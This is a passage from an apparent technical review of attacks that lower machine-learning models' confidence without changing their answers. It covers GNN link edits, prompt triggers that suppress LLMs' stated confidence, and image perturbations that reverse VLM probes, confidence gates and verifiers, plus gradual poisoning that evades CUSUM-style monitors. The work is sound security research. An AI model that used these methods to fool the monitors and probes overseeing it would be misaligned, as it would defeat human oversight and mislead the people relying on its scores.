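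A calibration check reveals the lowered scores because they are far below the model's actual accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the loan model rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In another test, Mirage lowered confidence only on pictures of willow trees, and the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows made up 1% of the data, so changing their scores alone could have moved the ECE by at most 0.02. So either the extra training also changed other scores, or the evaluation set contained a larger share of willows. A more careful owner might raise the overall ECE much less.

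The proposed audit therefore checks each confidence bin separately. An auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the owner runs the model on them. The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the results came from the actual model and that no bin's calibration error exceeds an agreed limit. The auditor never sees the model's parameters. The proof has to cover calibration as well as whether the model ran correctly, because the owner could have built the low confidence into the model's parameters.

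The time and communication required depend heavily on the size of the model. At the reported speeds, 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model. For a ResNet-50 that estimates age from photographs, they would take nearly four days and require about 1.3 terabytes of communication.

The reference cases must also include enough people from the targeted group. When *Confidential Guardian* removed more of that group from the reference set, Mirage became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group to look for could easily include too few. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can become miscalibrated by accident. A model that passes can still be vulnerable to outsiders who alter its inputs, because the audit tests it only on unaltered ones.

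## Attacks on graph, language and vision-language models

Most measurements so far come from image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and the confidence comes from the same list of probabilities as the label. An attacker working on a graph can only add or remove whole links, and a single link may change the confidence score a lot. In a text, the attacker has to change letters or words, and a reader may notice any of these changes.

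How far confidence can fall without changing the answer also depends on how the confidence is produced. In a softmax classifier, another class wins once the top probability falls far enough, so an attack that keeps the label can lower the confidence only to a certain point. A language model can instead write its confidence after its answer, as in "B, 80%", and that number could fall to 10% while the answer stays B. Other systems use a probe, a small network trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. The probe's score can also change a lot while the answer stays the same.

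### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation network, it might predict a paper's subject partly from the papers it cites. *The Confidence Trap* tests an attacker who knows the whole model but can alter only the target node's links. Similarly, a fraudster can make new transactions with their own account but not between other people's. In its standard form, the attack changes at most five links.

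The attacker chooses which links to change by using the gradient to estimate the effect of each change. Keeping the label is hard, since changing one link can be enough to flip it. The attack therefore scores each possible change by multiplying its estimated benefit by the estimated lead that the predicted class would still have over its nearest rival. A change that would flip the label leaves a negative lead, so it ranks at the bottom.

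Suppose the lead is 0.30 and the benefit of a change equals the lead it removes. A change that removes 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, while one that removes 0.15 scores 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The attack therefore favours changes that remove about half the lead and leave room for another. If the label flips, the attack next tries to restore it. It also explores up to five promising graphs at once, so a single bad choice doesn't end the attempt.

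| Attack | Successful attempts | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random link changes | 100 of 100 | 0.237 |
| Gradient attack without these additions | 76 of 100 | 0.285 |
| Full attack | 100 of 100 | 0.364 |

Random link changes lowered confidence about two-thirds as much as the full attack. In the earlier linear example, random pixel changes did almost nothing because thousands of tiny effects cancelled out. The effects of changing a handful of whole links are much less likely to cancel. An attacker who knows nothing about the model could therefore substantially lower a graph classifier's confidence, but couldn't do the same to an image classifier with small pixel changes.

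The effect on calibration depended heavily on how the network's owner had calibrated it. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all the logits by one fitted number. DCGC, a method designed for graphs, adjusts the weights of the links to favour the more informative ones. The table gives the ECE before and after the full attack on four citation networks:

| Network | Temperature scaling | DCGC |
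|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 → 0.089 | 0.047 → 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 → 0.069 | 0.018 → 0.030 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.054 → 0.058 |
| PubMed | 0.055 → 0.135 | 0.055 → 0.065 |

The fall in ECE on Cora doesn't necessarily mean that DCGC stopped the attack there, since a mild attack can lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

These values probably aren't comparable with the larger ones, 0.36 to 0.57, that Obadinma and colleagues measured on images. The proof in *The Confidence Trap* uses a class-wise ECE, which averages the error over every class and not just the predicted one. Taking 0.36 from the top class and spreading it over the others changes the probabilities by 0.72 in total. Averaged over Cora's seven classes, that is about 0.10, close to the measured 0.089. For OGBN-Arxiv, a larger network with 40 classes, the same calculation gives 0.018, and the measured value with temperature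 scaling was 0.016. If the experiments used this formula, an ECE of 0.09 on Cora means confidence fell by roughly a third.

### Confidence stated in words

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the confidence scores that language models write with their answers. They ran most of their tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so confidence may not drop by the same amount in current models. The questions came from three benchmarks: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning).

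The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways. In the first three, the model gave an answer and a percentage immediately, reasoned before giving both, or gave a percentage for each step and then an overall one. In the fourth, the model answered several times and they averaged the percentages.

Some attackers edit the question given to the model. They delete each word in turn to see how much the model's stated confidence changes, then misspell the most influential words or replace them with synonyms. A cruder attack swaps, removes and replaces words at random until confidence drops. Both attacks must keep the question's meaning roughly the same. They work on closed models because they need only the model's replies.

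Another group adds a string of words, called a trigger, to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. To find triggers, they start from random words related to uncertainty, keep the strings that lower average confidence most, recombine them and repeat. In a variant, GPT-4 rewrites the triggers to read more naturally. One trigger can affect every later question, including those from innocent users.

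The table averages the results over the three benchmarks and four prompts:

| Attack | Model | Average drop (points) | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 22% |
| Random word edits | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42% |
| Random word edits | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 13% |
| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% |
| Random uncertainty words | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% |
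| Natural-sounding trigger | Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 7% |
| Natural-sounding trigger | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 7% |

The average drops include many questions on which confidence did not fall. Random word edits lowered confidence on only 42.5% of questions, but by 17.6 points on those. The largest average drop from a trigger was 29.5 points, on Llama-3-8B with the prompt that asks for reasoning first. That trigger also changed every answer that had been correct, so it hardly counts as a confidence reduction attack.

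Many of these answer changes seem to come from cluttering the prompt. Adding twenty random words about uncertainty changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers but barely changed its average confidence. The natural-sounding triggers come much closer to a pure confidence reduction attack. In their best case, they lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 16.7 points and changed only 5% of its correct answers.

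Prompts that initially produced lower confidence were easier to attack. On StrategyQA, random word edits lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85.5% to 66.9% when it had to rate every step, but only from 96.1% to 95.1% when it answered directly. The smaller drop doesn't make the direct prompt better, because a score that barely changes when most of the question is missing is hard to lower but not much use. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one after another, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone.

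Instructing the models to change how they expressed confidence caused very large shifts in the confidence they reported. An attacker who can edit the system prompt may therefore not need to search for an effective phrase, although an operator reading the prompt would spot such an instruction sooner than an odd phrase.

Obadinma and Zhu also tried to defend against the natural-sounding triggers by paraphrasing each prompt, or by scrambling some of its characters and combining several replies. On Llama-3-8B, these defenses did little to weaken the attack, and they changed the stated confidence for 34% to 100% of prompts that contained no trigger, depending on the test.

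### Vision-language models: reversing confidence behind a fixed answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four that are small by current standards, with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model, they chose 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks of questions about pictures (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE), with half of each set being questions the model answered correctly.

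The attacker has access to the model's gradients and changes only the image, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 (ε = 0.031). The answer must stay exactly the same. During the search, the logit of every token in the answer must be at least one higher than that of the next most likely token. Afterwards, the researchers run the model again on the saved image file and discard the item if the answer differs. Of 12,000 items, 41 failed this check.

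Like ACE, this is a mixed attack, so its results overstate what lowering confidence alone would do.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked seven confidence scores, which they call readouts:

- the probability the model gives to the words of its answer;
- P(IK), a probe that reads the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it answers;
- SAPLMA, a probe that reads it at the end of the answer;
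- CCPS, which measures how well the answer holds up when the internal activity changes slightly, and a variant of it that is easier to attack by gradient;
- FULL, which combines the individual readouts;
- COUPLED, a probe that looks only at the internal directions that determine the answer.

On clean images, the median AUROC of the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, it fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations. An AUROC of 0.09 means a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one only 9% of the time, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. Of the 84 results, 83 were below 0.5. The exception was COUPLED for Molmo on POPE, at 0.520, which is about the same as guessing.

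To do this, the attacker has to know which answers are right. A more realistic attacker can use the model's clean confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on the two probes for which they had separate data to set the line between high and low. The AUROC, averaged over the two, fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, and the result was worse than guessing in all twelve combinations. A result near zero was unlikely because this attacker inherits the mistakes in the clean scores. For example, exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 gives 0.20.

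Part of the damage comes from questions that share an answer. POPE asks whether an object is in the picture, so the answer is always yes or no. For three of the models, about half of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer therefore had the same wording. The score cannot use the answer's wording to separate such a pair. With InternVL, the attack could make the scores overlap in at least 99.8% of these pairs, whichever readout it attacked. With COUPLED on Molmo, it could do so in only 36%, which is why that result alone stayed near 0.5.

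Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested longer answers, no two of which are alike, to see whether the attack depends on this overlap. Most of the models wrote at length only when prompted to reason first. On Gemma and Molmo, the two probes still fell below chance, to between 0.38 and 0.43. On InternVL and LLaVA, they stayed above chance, at 0.58 to 0.62 compared with 0.62 to 0.70 on clean images. The probability of the answer's words fell below chance on all four models. They checked model size, usual answer length and several other possible causes, but none explained why the probes stayed above chance on two of the models.

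### When the output distribution hardly moves

An attack that keeps the answer fixed can still change the model's confidence in it. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the attack only has to keep the same word most probable. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 55%, the answer is unchanged but the model is less confident in it, and a probe that detected this drop would be working correctly.

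Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore limited how far the whole distribution could move. They allowed a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.2 nats between the clean and attacked distributions at each position (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). For SAPLMA, the limited attack reduced the AUROC by 62% as much as the unlimited attack on average. For LLaVA on GQA, for example, the unlimited attack lowered the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.007, and the limited one lowered it to 0.453, a fall 48% as large. For P(IK), the limited attack's reduction was 69% as large as the unlimited attack's.

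How much this proves depends on how tight the limit is, and on three of the models it was loose. The 0.2-nat limit was 22 to 68 times as large as the shift in their distributions when the pixels were changed harmlessly by one brightness level. Some of the remaining effect could therefore still have come through the output.

Gemma is much more sensitive, and the same harmless change shifted its distribution by 0.11 nats. Under the limit, answers sampled from the attacked model differed from the clean model's answers no more than two sets of clean samples differed from each other, yet 83% to 93% of the effect remained. The Gemma result is the best evidence that a probe's score can reverse while the model's behaviour stays the same. The test used only 100 to 150 questions per combination, with 120 for Gemma.

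At a stricter limit of 0.05 nats, an average of 36% survived. The AUROC stayed well below 0.5 only on Gemma and returned to around 0.5 or higher on the other models. So the probes on those other models rely partly on the model's confidence in its words. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent of the Gemma result, because its confidence is one of its output probabilities and an attacker can't change it without changing the output.

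### A gate that does worse than no gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then used the FULL readout as a confidence gate, with a fixed threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. One attack targeted the probability of the answer's words rather than the gate, but it still caused the gate to accept between 4.4% and 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

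Half of the test questions had wrong answers, which exaggerates the harm, because the models are right more often than that in ordinary use. The next table adjusts for their normal accuracy on each benchmark. The percentages are the accuracy of accepted answers in four of the twelve combinations:

| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, clean | Gate, attack on word probability | Gate, attack on the gate itself |
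|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, POPE | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA, GQA | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Molmo, POPE | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, GQA | 75.2% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 56.5% |

The gate helped every time on clean images. In eight of the twelve combinations, the attack on word probability made the gate worse than accepting everything, and an attack aimed at the gate did so in all twelve. These results are for an attacker who alters every image and knows which answers are right.

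A looser threshold reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The AURC, averaged over five of the readouts and all thresholds, rose from 0.30 to 0.80. A random ranking would score 0.50 with half the answers wrong.

Few attackers could do this today. They would need control of the image file and the gradients of the answering model, which in practice means a model with public weights. They would also have to compute a separate change for every image, because the researchers found no single pattern that worked on all of them. Images made for one model had little effect on another.

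A change of 8 levels may also be visible, since people looking for tampering in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment usually saw one. On LPIPS, the perceptual distance described earlier, the altered images were about as far from the originals as images cropped by two pixels and resized. A minority of the altered images showed the change on close inspection. Resaving the image as a JPEG at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two-thirds.

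### Training a sturdier probe

Adversarial training is a common way to harden an image classifier. Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied it to the probes, penalising any probe whose score changed under attack. They decided in advance that, to count as a success, the AUROC had to stay above 0.55 under attack and, on clean images, beat that of a score based only on how often each answer is right.

No probe met both conditions. For Gemma on POPE, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack, while the heaviest gave 0.629 and 0.385. LLaVA on POPE came closest, with 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. A probe could have met both conditions with a score only slightly better than guessing under attack.

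A plausible reason for the trade-off is that the researchers left the vision-language model unchanged, so the probe could only choose which parts of the model's internal activity to use. If the attack changes the same parts that show whether an answer is right, a probe that ignores them also loses that information. Retraining the whole model might avoid this, but they didn't try it. For eleven of the twelve combinations, they also trained against a weaker attack than they tested with, so training against a stronger attack might work somewhat better.

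### Asking a second model

An operator could also have a separately trained model judge from the image and question whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairings of an answering model with such a verifier, giving the attacker increasing access to the verifier. They could only approximate the verifier's gradients for three of the pairings, so the last column omits those three.

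| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC, all 12 pairings | AUROC, 9 pairings with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees only its verdicts | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Has its gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

An attacker with no access to the verifier uses images designed to fool the answering model. On those images, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.571, compared with about 0.05 for the answering model's own readout. However, 0.571 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the verifiers performed worse than the internal readouts even on clean images.

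Seeing the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts didn't help the attacker. The AUROC was slightly higher than with no access, because searching with the verdicts found less effective images than reusing those made for the answering model. When the attacker could see the verifier's scores, the average AUROC across all twelve pairings fell below 0.5. This took 600 queries per image and none of the verifier's gradients. Hiding the verifier's parameters while publishing its scores would therefore give limited protection.

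When Molmo checked Gemma's answers, its AUROC was 0.754 on clean images and 0.744 when the attacker had Molmo's gradients. This small drop could easily have given a false impression of safety, because the attacker was following approximate gradients that didn't match the function being scored.

The verdicts that survived the query attacks were mostly those with the highest initial confidence. In the strongest pairing, the scores that the attacker couldn't push across the decision threshold started an average of 0.335 away from it, compared with 0.047 for those that crossed.

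## When quiet degradation does more harm than open failure

Obadinma and colleagues call attacks that keep the label "insidious and hard to detect". Much of the concern about them comes from the idea that a small fault nobody notices can cost more than a large one that someone fixes at once. Obadinma and colleagues measured changes in the scores, though, not harm to the people who rely on them. Whether the idea is right depends on a simple product:

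$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm per day}\times\text{days until detection and repair}$$

A quieter attack does less harm each day but lasts longer. It does more harm in total only if its duration grows faster than its daily harm shrinks.

### A monitor that adds up small shifts

The single-batch alarm described earlier judges each batch on its own, so it forgets yesterday's slightly low average. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that alarms of this kind can take unacceptably long to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, now known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall of $d$ standard deviations in the daily average confidence. If $x_n$ is how far day $n$'s average lies below normal, in standard deviations, the total is

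$$S_n=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{n-1}+d\,(x_n-d/2)\bigr)$$

and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set threshold. On normal days $x_n$ averages zero, so the total tends to sink back to zero. Once an attack has lowered the average by $d$, the total gains $d^2/2$ a day on average.

With $d=1$, five days at 0.8, 1.4, −0.3, 1.2 and 1.6 standard deviations below normal take the total to 0.3, 1.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.2. None of those days would trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations, but the total is climbing.

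In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such monitor can be. Let $A$ be the average number of days between false alarms. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, over every day on which the change might begin and every set of readings that might precede it. When false alarms are rare, no monitor can beat a delay of about $\ln A$ divided by the average daily gain, and CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln A$ achieves it. For a fall of $d$ standard deviations, that gives

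$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{2\ln A}{d^2}$$

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) sets out the argument and adds George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false alarm rate. Lorden's result assumes that each day's reading is independent of the last, an assumption that fails if fog lasts a week. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent readings.

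The square in the formula helps a quiet attacker because halving the shift quadruples the detection delay, even for the best possible monitor. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate this with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which is invisible on a plot of the readings. A related algorithm needed about 500 readings to detect it.

### An illustrative model

In this illustrative model, an attack shifts the daily average by $d$ standard deviations and does $d$ units of harm per day. The operator allows one false alarm in $A = 1{,}000$ days and stops the attack as soon as the alarm goes off. Total harm is then $2\ln A/d$, so it is larger for smaller shifts.

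Lorden's threshold guarantees at least 1,000 days between false alarms, but it is higher than necessary for small shifts. At a shift of 0.5, false alarms would come about once in 14,000 days. The last two columns show what happens if the operator lowers the threshold until false alarms come once in 1,000 days, using a standard approximation.

| Shift $d$ | Delay, Lorden's threshold | Total harm | Delay, adjusted threshold | Total harm |
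|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 days | 6.9 | 3.3 days | 6.6 |
| 1 | 14 days | 13.8 | 10 days | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 55 days | 27.6 | 31 days | 15.5 |
| 0.195 | 363 days | 71 | 115 days | 22 |
| 0.1 | More than a year | 36.5 in a year | 243 days | 24 |

With Lorden's threshold, the worst attack over a year is a shift of about 0.19, which the monitor catches just as the year ends. A smaller shift goes undetected all year but does less harm each day. With the adjusted threshold, the worst shift is about 0.1 and does 24 units of harm. The quiet attack still does nearly four times as much harm as the loud one, compared with ten times under Lorden's threshold.

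In the earlier monitoring example, with 1,000 predictions per batch, each attacked prediction moved the average by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a batch is a day's traffic, a shift of 2 standard deviations means about 21 attacked predictions a day, and a shift of 0.5 means about five. With Lorden's threshold, the attacker would alter about 73 predictions before the alarm went off at the larger shift, and about 290 at the smaller one.

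CUSUM shortens quiet attacks considerably. The three-standard-deviation alarm would take an average of 161 days to catch a shift of 0.5, compared with 31 for CUSUM with the adjusted threshold. But the table assumes the operator has tuned CUSUM to the exact size of the shift, which only the attacker knows in advance. According to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), a monitor built without that knowledge should do worse than one designed for the true change. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor tuned to a shift of 1 would take about 210 days to catch a shift of 0.2, while one tuned to 0.2 would take about 110.

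### Where the claim fails

The result depends on daily harm growing in proportion to the shift. If daily harm grew with the square of the shift, a smaller shift would cut daily harm by the same factor as it lengthened the delay, and with Lorden's threshold every attack the monitor caught would do the same 13.8 units of harm. If daily harm grew faster than the square, the loud attack would do more harm.

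A small shift can do more harm than a large one when cases go to a review queue. If reviewers are already working at full capacity, every extra case joins a backlog, so harm per day rises for as long as the attack lasts. The total time that cases spend waiting grows with the square of the attack's duration. On this measure, a shift of 0.5 does 64 times as much harm as a shift of 2 by the time the alarm goes off.

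Small drops may also do no harm. A prediction that falls from 97% to 93% still passes a 90% gate, and reviewers with time to spare can absorb a few extra cases. Suppose only the part of a shift beyond half a standard deviation does harm. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations then does none, a shift of 1 does 6.9 units of harm, and a shift of 2 does 5.2. An attacker would gain little by being quiet and could easily make the shift too small to do harm.

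Some errors are so harmful that how long an attack lasts hardly matters. If one wrong label causes a crash that does 100 units of harm, it outweighs even the worst quiet attack in the table, which does 71 units over a year.

An independent audit can also end a quiet attack early. If the audit runs every 30 days, a shift of 0.5 does at most 15 units of harm instead of 27.6, and the worst case under Lorden's threshold falls from 71 to about 20. The audit has to compare confidence with accuracy rather than check accuracy alone.

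The claim also holds only if someone can stop a loud attack quickly. If the attack continues for 14 days after the alarm, the loud attack, with a shift of 2, does another 28 units of harm, and the quiet one, with a shift of 0.5, does another 7. Their totals are then almost equal, at about 35. If the repair takes any longer, the loud attack does more harm.

### Gradual and sudden poisoning

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compared a gradual attack with a sudden one, although the target was not a classifier's confidence. It studied a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a large computer network and flags departures from it. Every week the detector retrains on the previous week's data, leaving out anything it flagged. An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends junk traffic along it, so that the detector comes to accept large swings there as normal.

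On clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker did all the poisoning in one week, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of missed floods to 28%. Getting to 50% took about 18% more traffic.

In the gradual version, which Rubinstein and colleagues call the "Boiling Frog" attack, the junk traffic grows from week to week:

| Weekly growth in traffic | Floods missed after three weeks | Junk traffic the detector rejected |
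|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | About 5% throughout |
| 15% | More than 70% | More at first, falling to about 5% after a month |

Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% in three weeks, not much less than the 18% the sudden attack needed. Gradual growth helps the attacker mainly because each week looks much like the one before. The detector also learns from each week's junk, so the next week's looks more normal.

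Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attack on simulated traffic because their six months of real data varied too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. They measured how many floods the detector missed after the poisoning, not the harm done during it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that gradual change can evade a monitor that keeps relearning what is normal, but not the full claim that quiet degradation does more total harm than open failure.

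The result may not hold for other detectors. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors for industrial control systems. The detectors used autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal readings. They found these detectors robust to poisoning, even though the detectors retrained on new data as they ran.

CUSUM has the same weakness if the operator keeps updating its baseline. Suppose an attacker lowers average confidence by half a standard deviation every week. A monitor with a fixed baseline, tuned to a shift of that size, would typically catch this in the third week. One that resets its baseline every week would measure only the latest drop, and would almost never detect it from seven days of data. After eight weeks, average confidence would be four standard deviations below where it started, and the monitor's baseline would have fallen with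 it.

### What wrong confidence does to users

Lowered confidence can keep doing harm after the attack stops if people have learned to distrust the system. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

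Each person saw 60 questions. For the control group, confidence was a useful guide throughout. Two other groups saw ten normal questions, then five with misleading confidence, then 45 normal ones. In one of these groups, the five answers were right but had confidence between 10% and 40%, compared with the usual 45% to 85% for right answers. In the other, the five answers were wrong but had confidence between 70% and 100%.

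| Five misleading answers | Average gain per question afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 5.2 cents |
| Right, with low confidence | 4.2 cents |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 4.0 cents |

The underconfident answers cost people almost as much as the confident errors (1.0 cent per question compared with 1.2), but people's bets fell much less after the underconfident answers. The claim that quiet degradation can do more harm than open failure depends on this combination of similar losses and a weaker reaction.

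The game makes the two faults look more alike than they often are. Winning and losing bets were for equal amounts, but Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that having a doctor check a scan by hand is a smaller loss than a misdiagnosis. The average session lasted less than seven minutes, so "afterwards" means a few minutes later. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

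In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people also ignored more of an AI's advice when it was underconfident, and so gained less accuracy from it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested explanations designed to mislead people and found that trust fell slightly over a series of tasks. Trust was lower after long runs of attacks that people had detected (correlation −0.28) and higher after long runs of correct explanations (0.32). This suggests that trust can recover, though both correlations were modest.

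People may also learn to correct for a misleading score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants practised using only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right. If an AI always reported 55% when it was right 90% of the time, users could in principle learn to read 55% as 90%. That would be much harder during an attack on selected inputs, because a 55% score would sometimes come from a doctored image and sometimes from a truly difficult one.

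None of these experiments shows what months of needless referrals would do to a professional reviewer. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, which is too short to show whether the effects persist.

### False alarms and how staff respond

The illustrative model assumes that staff act on every alarm. If they ignored every alarm for a year, a shift of 2 would do 730 units of harm and a shift of 0.5 would do about 183, so the loud attack would do more harm. The claim therefore applies more to well-run systems than to neglected ones.

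One false alarm in 1,000 days is unlikely to cause alarm fatigue. But an operator who wants to catch attacks on single cameras has to monitor each camera separately, and 1,000 such monitors would together produce about one false alarm a day. To get back to one in 1,000 days overall, each monitor could produce only one in a million days. The detection delay is proportional to the logarithm of that interval, so it would only double. Accepting the longer delay is much better than ignoring alarms because there are too many.

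Marshall and colleagues ask security reviewers whether they could find out why a model's confidence had "suddenly" dropped, and which data had caused the drop. This is a good question, but a patient attacker would avoid sudden drops. Marshall and colleagues come closer to the problem when they ask how the operator would know if outputs were wrong but no errors were reported.

### How a temporary attack causes lasting damage

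An attack that never changes a label can still lead to wrong decisions if staff lower the gate's threshold to cope with it. In the earlier queue example, the gate referred 500 of 10,000 cases a day to reviewers until an attack added 380 more. Suppose a manager lowers the threshold until referrals are back to 500. If the attack has pushed its targets down to near-ties, they stay below the new threshold, and the 380 cases that now pass are unattacked ones that the classifier was already unsure about. If it gets a fifth of them wrong, 76 errors a day that reviewers used to correct now go through.

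When the attack stops, referrals fall to 120 a day. That looks like an improvement, so nobody has an obvious reason to raise the threshold again, and the 76 errors a day continue. If the attacker had left the scores just below the old threshold, the lasting damage would have been much smaller, because a small adjustment would have been enough to accept the correctly classified cases again.

Recalibrating the scores on attacked data causes a similar problem. Suppose that most predictions with 55% confidence come from the attack and are right 90% of the time. An operator who checks confidence against accuracy will conclude that the classifier is underconfident and adjust it to report close to 90% for those cases. Once the attack ends, an ambiguous input that would have scored 55% also gets close to 90%, and may pass the gate.

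Retraining the classifier itself is less clearly harmful. If reviewers have confirmed the labels of the attacked images, training on them may make the classifier more resistant to similar changes. It is more dangerous to update anything that determines which scores count as normal or high enough, such as the monitor's baseline, the calibration or the gate's threshold.

### Field cases and the severity rating

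None of the research described so far documents a deliberate confidence reduction attack on a working system. The experiments used test data, simulations or people recruited for a study. The nearest real case is the phishing detector mentioned at the start, where pages altered by attackers were among the inputs marked as uncertain, presumably against the attackers' wishes. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of how often they happen, because these studies were not surveys of incidents. An operator who had suffered one might also have blamed the drop in confidence on bad weather or an ageing camera.

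Without field data, the severity rating has to rest on how much harm each error does and how long the attack lasts. Marshall and colleagues rate confidence reduction as severe as random misclassification and less severe than the targeted kinds. In the illustrative model, a quiet attack does about four to ten times as much total harm as a shift of 2 that someone stops at once. If a wrong label does more than ten times as much harm as a lowered score, the misclassification attack does more harm even after the quiet attack has run for a year. A missed tumour would easily do more than ten times the harm of an unnecessary second reading, which justifies the lower rating. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, the two faults do nearly the same harm, so duration would determine which attack is worse.

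This comparison makes confidence reduction look more harmful relative to open failure because it assumes that people notice wrong labels quickly, which they may not. Kalita and Singh's attack made a network more confident in its wrong labels than it was on clean images, so a monitor looking for low confidence would miss it. An attacker who changed only a few labels a day could cause harmful errors for a long time before anyone noticed.

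A lower severity rating is hardest to defend when a low confidence score removes a safeguard instead of triggering it. An object detector that discards a pedestrian's box because the score is too low can cause the same accident as one that mislabels the pedestrian. Because a fixed rating for all confidence reduction attacks would miss this difference, a security review could rate each system separately, based on what it does with a low score, how many more cases its reviewers can handle, and whether anyone can lower the threshold without checking why referrals have risen.

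## Which defences work and what they cost

Obadinma and colleagues tested twelve defences against their mixed attack. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose under attack with every one of them. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Defence | What it changes | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, clean → attacked, CIFAR-100 | ECE, clean → attacked, road signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.1% | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
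| Temperature scaling | Reported scores | 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| Compression scaling | Reported scores | 88.0% | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.019 → 0.097 |
| AAA | Reported scores | 88.0% | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | The network | 79.0% | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | The network | 84.2% | 0.048 → 0.504 | 0.020 → 0.324 |

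### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling is easy to fit because it has only one parameter, the temperature that divides the logits. Most networks are overconfident on the clean data used for fitting, so the temperature usually comes out above 1 and lowers the scores. During a confidence reduction attack, this lowers scores that the attack has already reduced. A temperature of 1.5 would take the stop sign in the first example from 84% to 71% before the attack, and from 54% to 48% after it.

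A softmax temperature below 1 would raise the confidence scores but couldn't undo the attack. If two classes tie for the highest score, they tie at any temperature, so confidence stays at 50% or lower. The lower temperature would also raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions.

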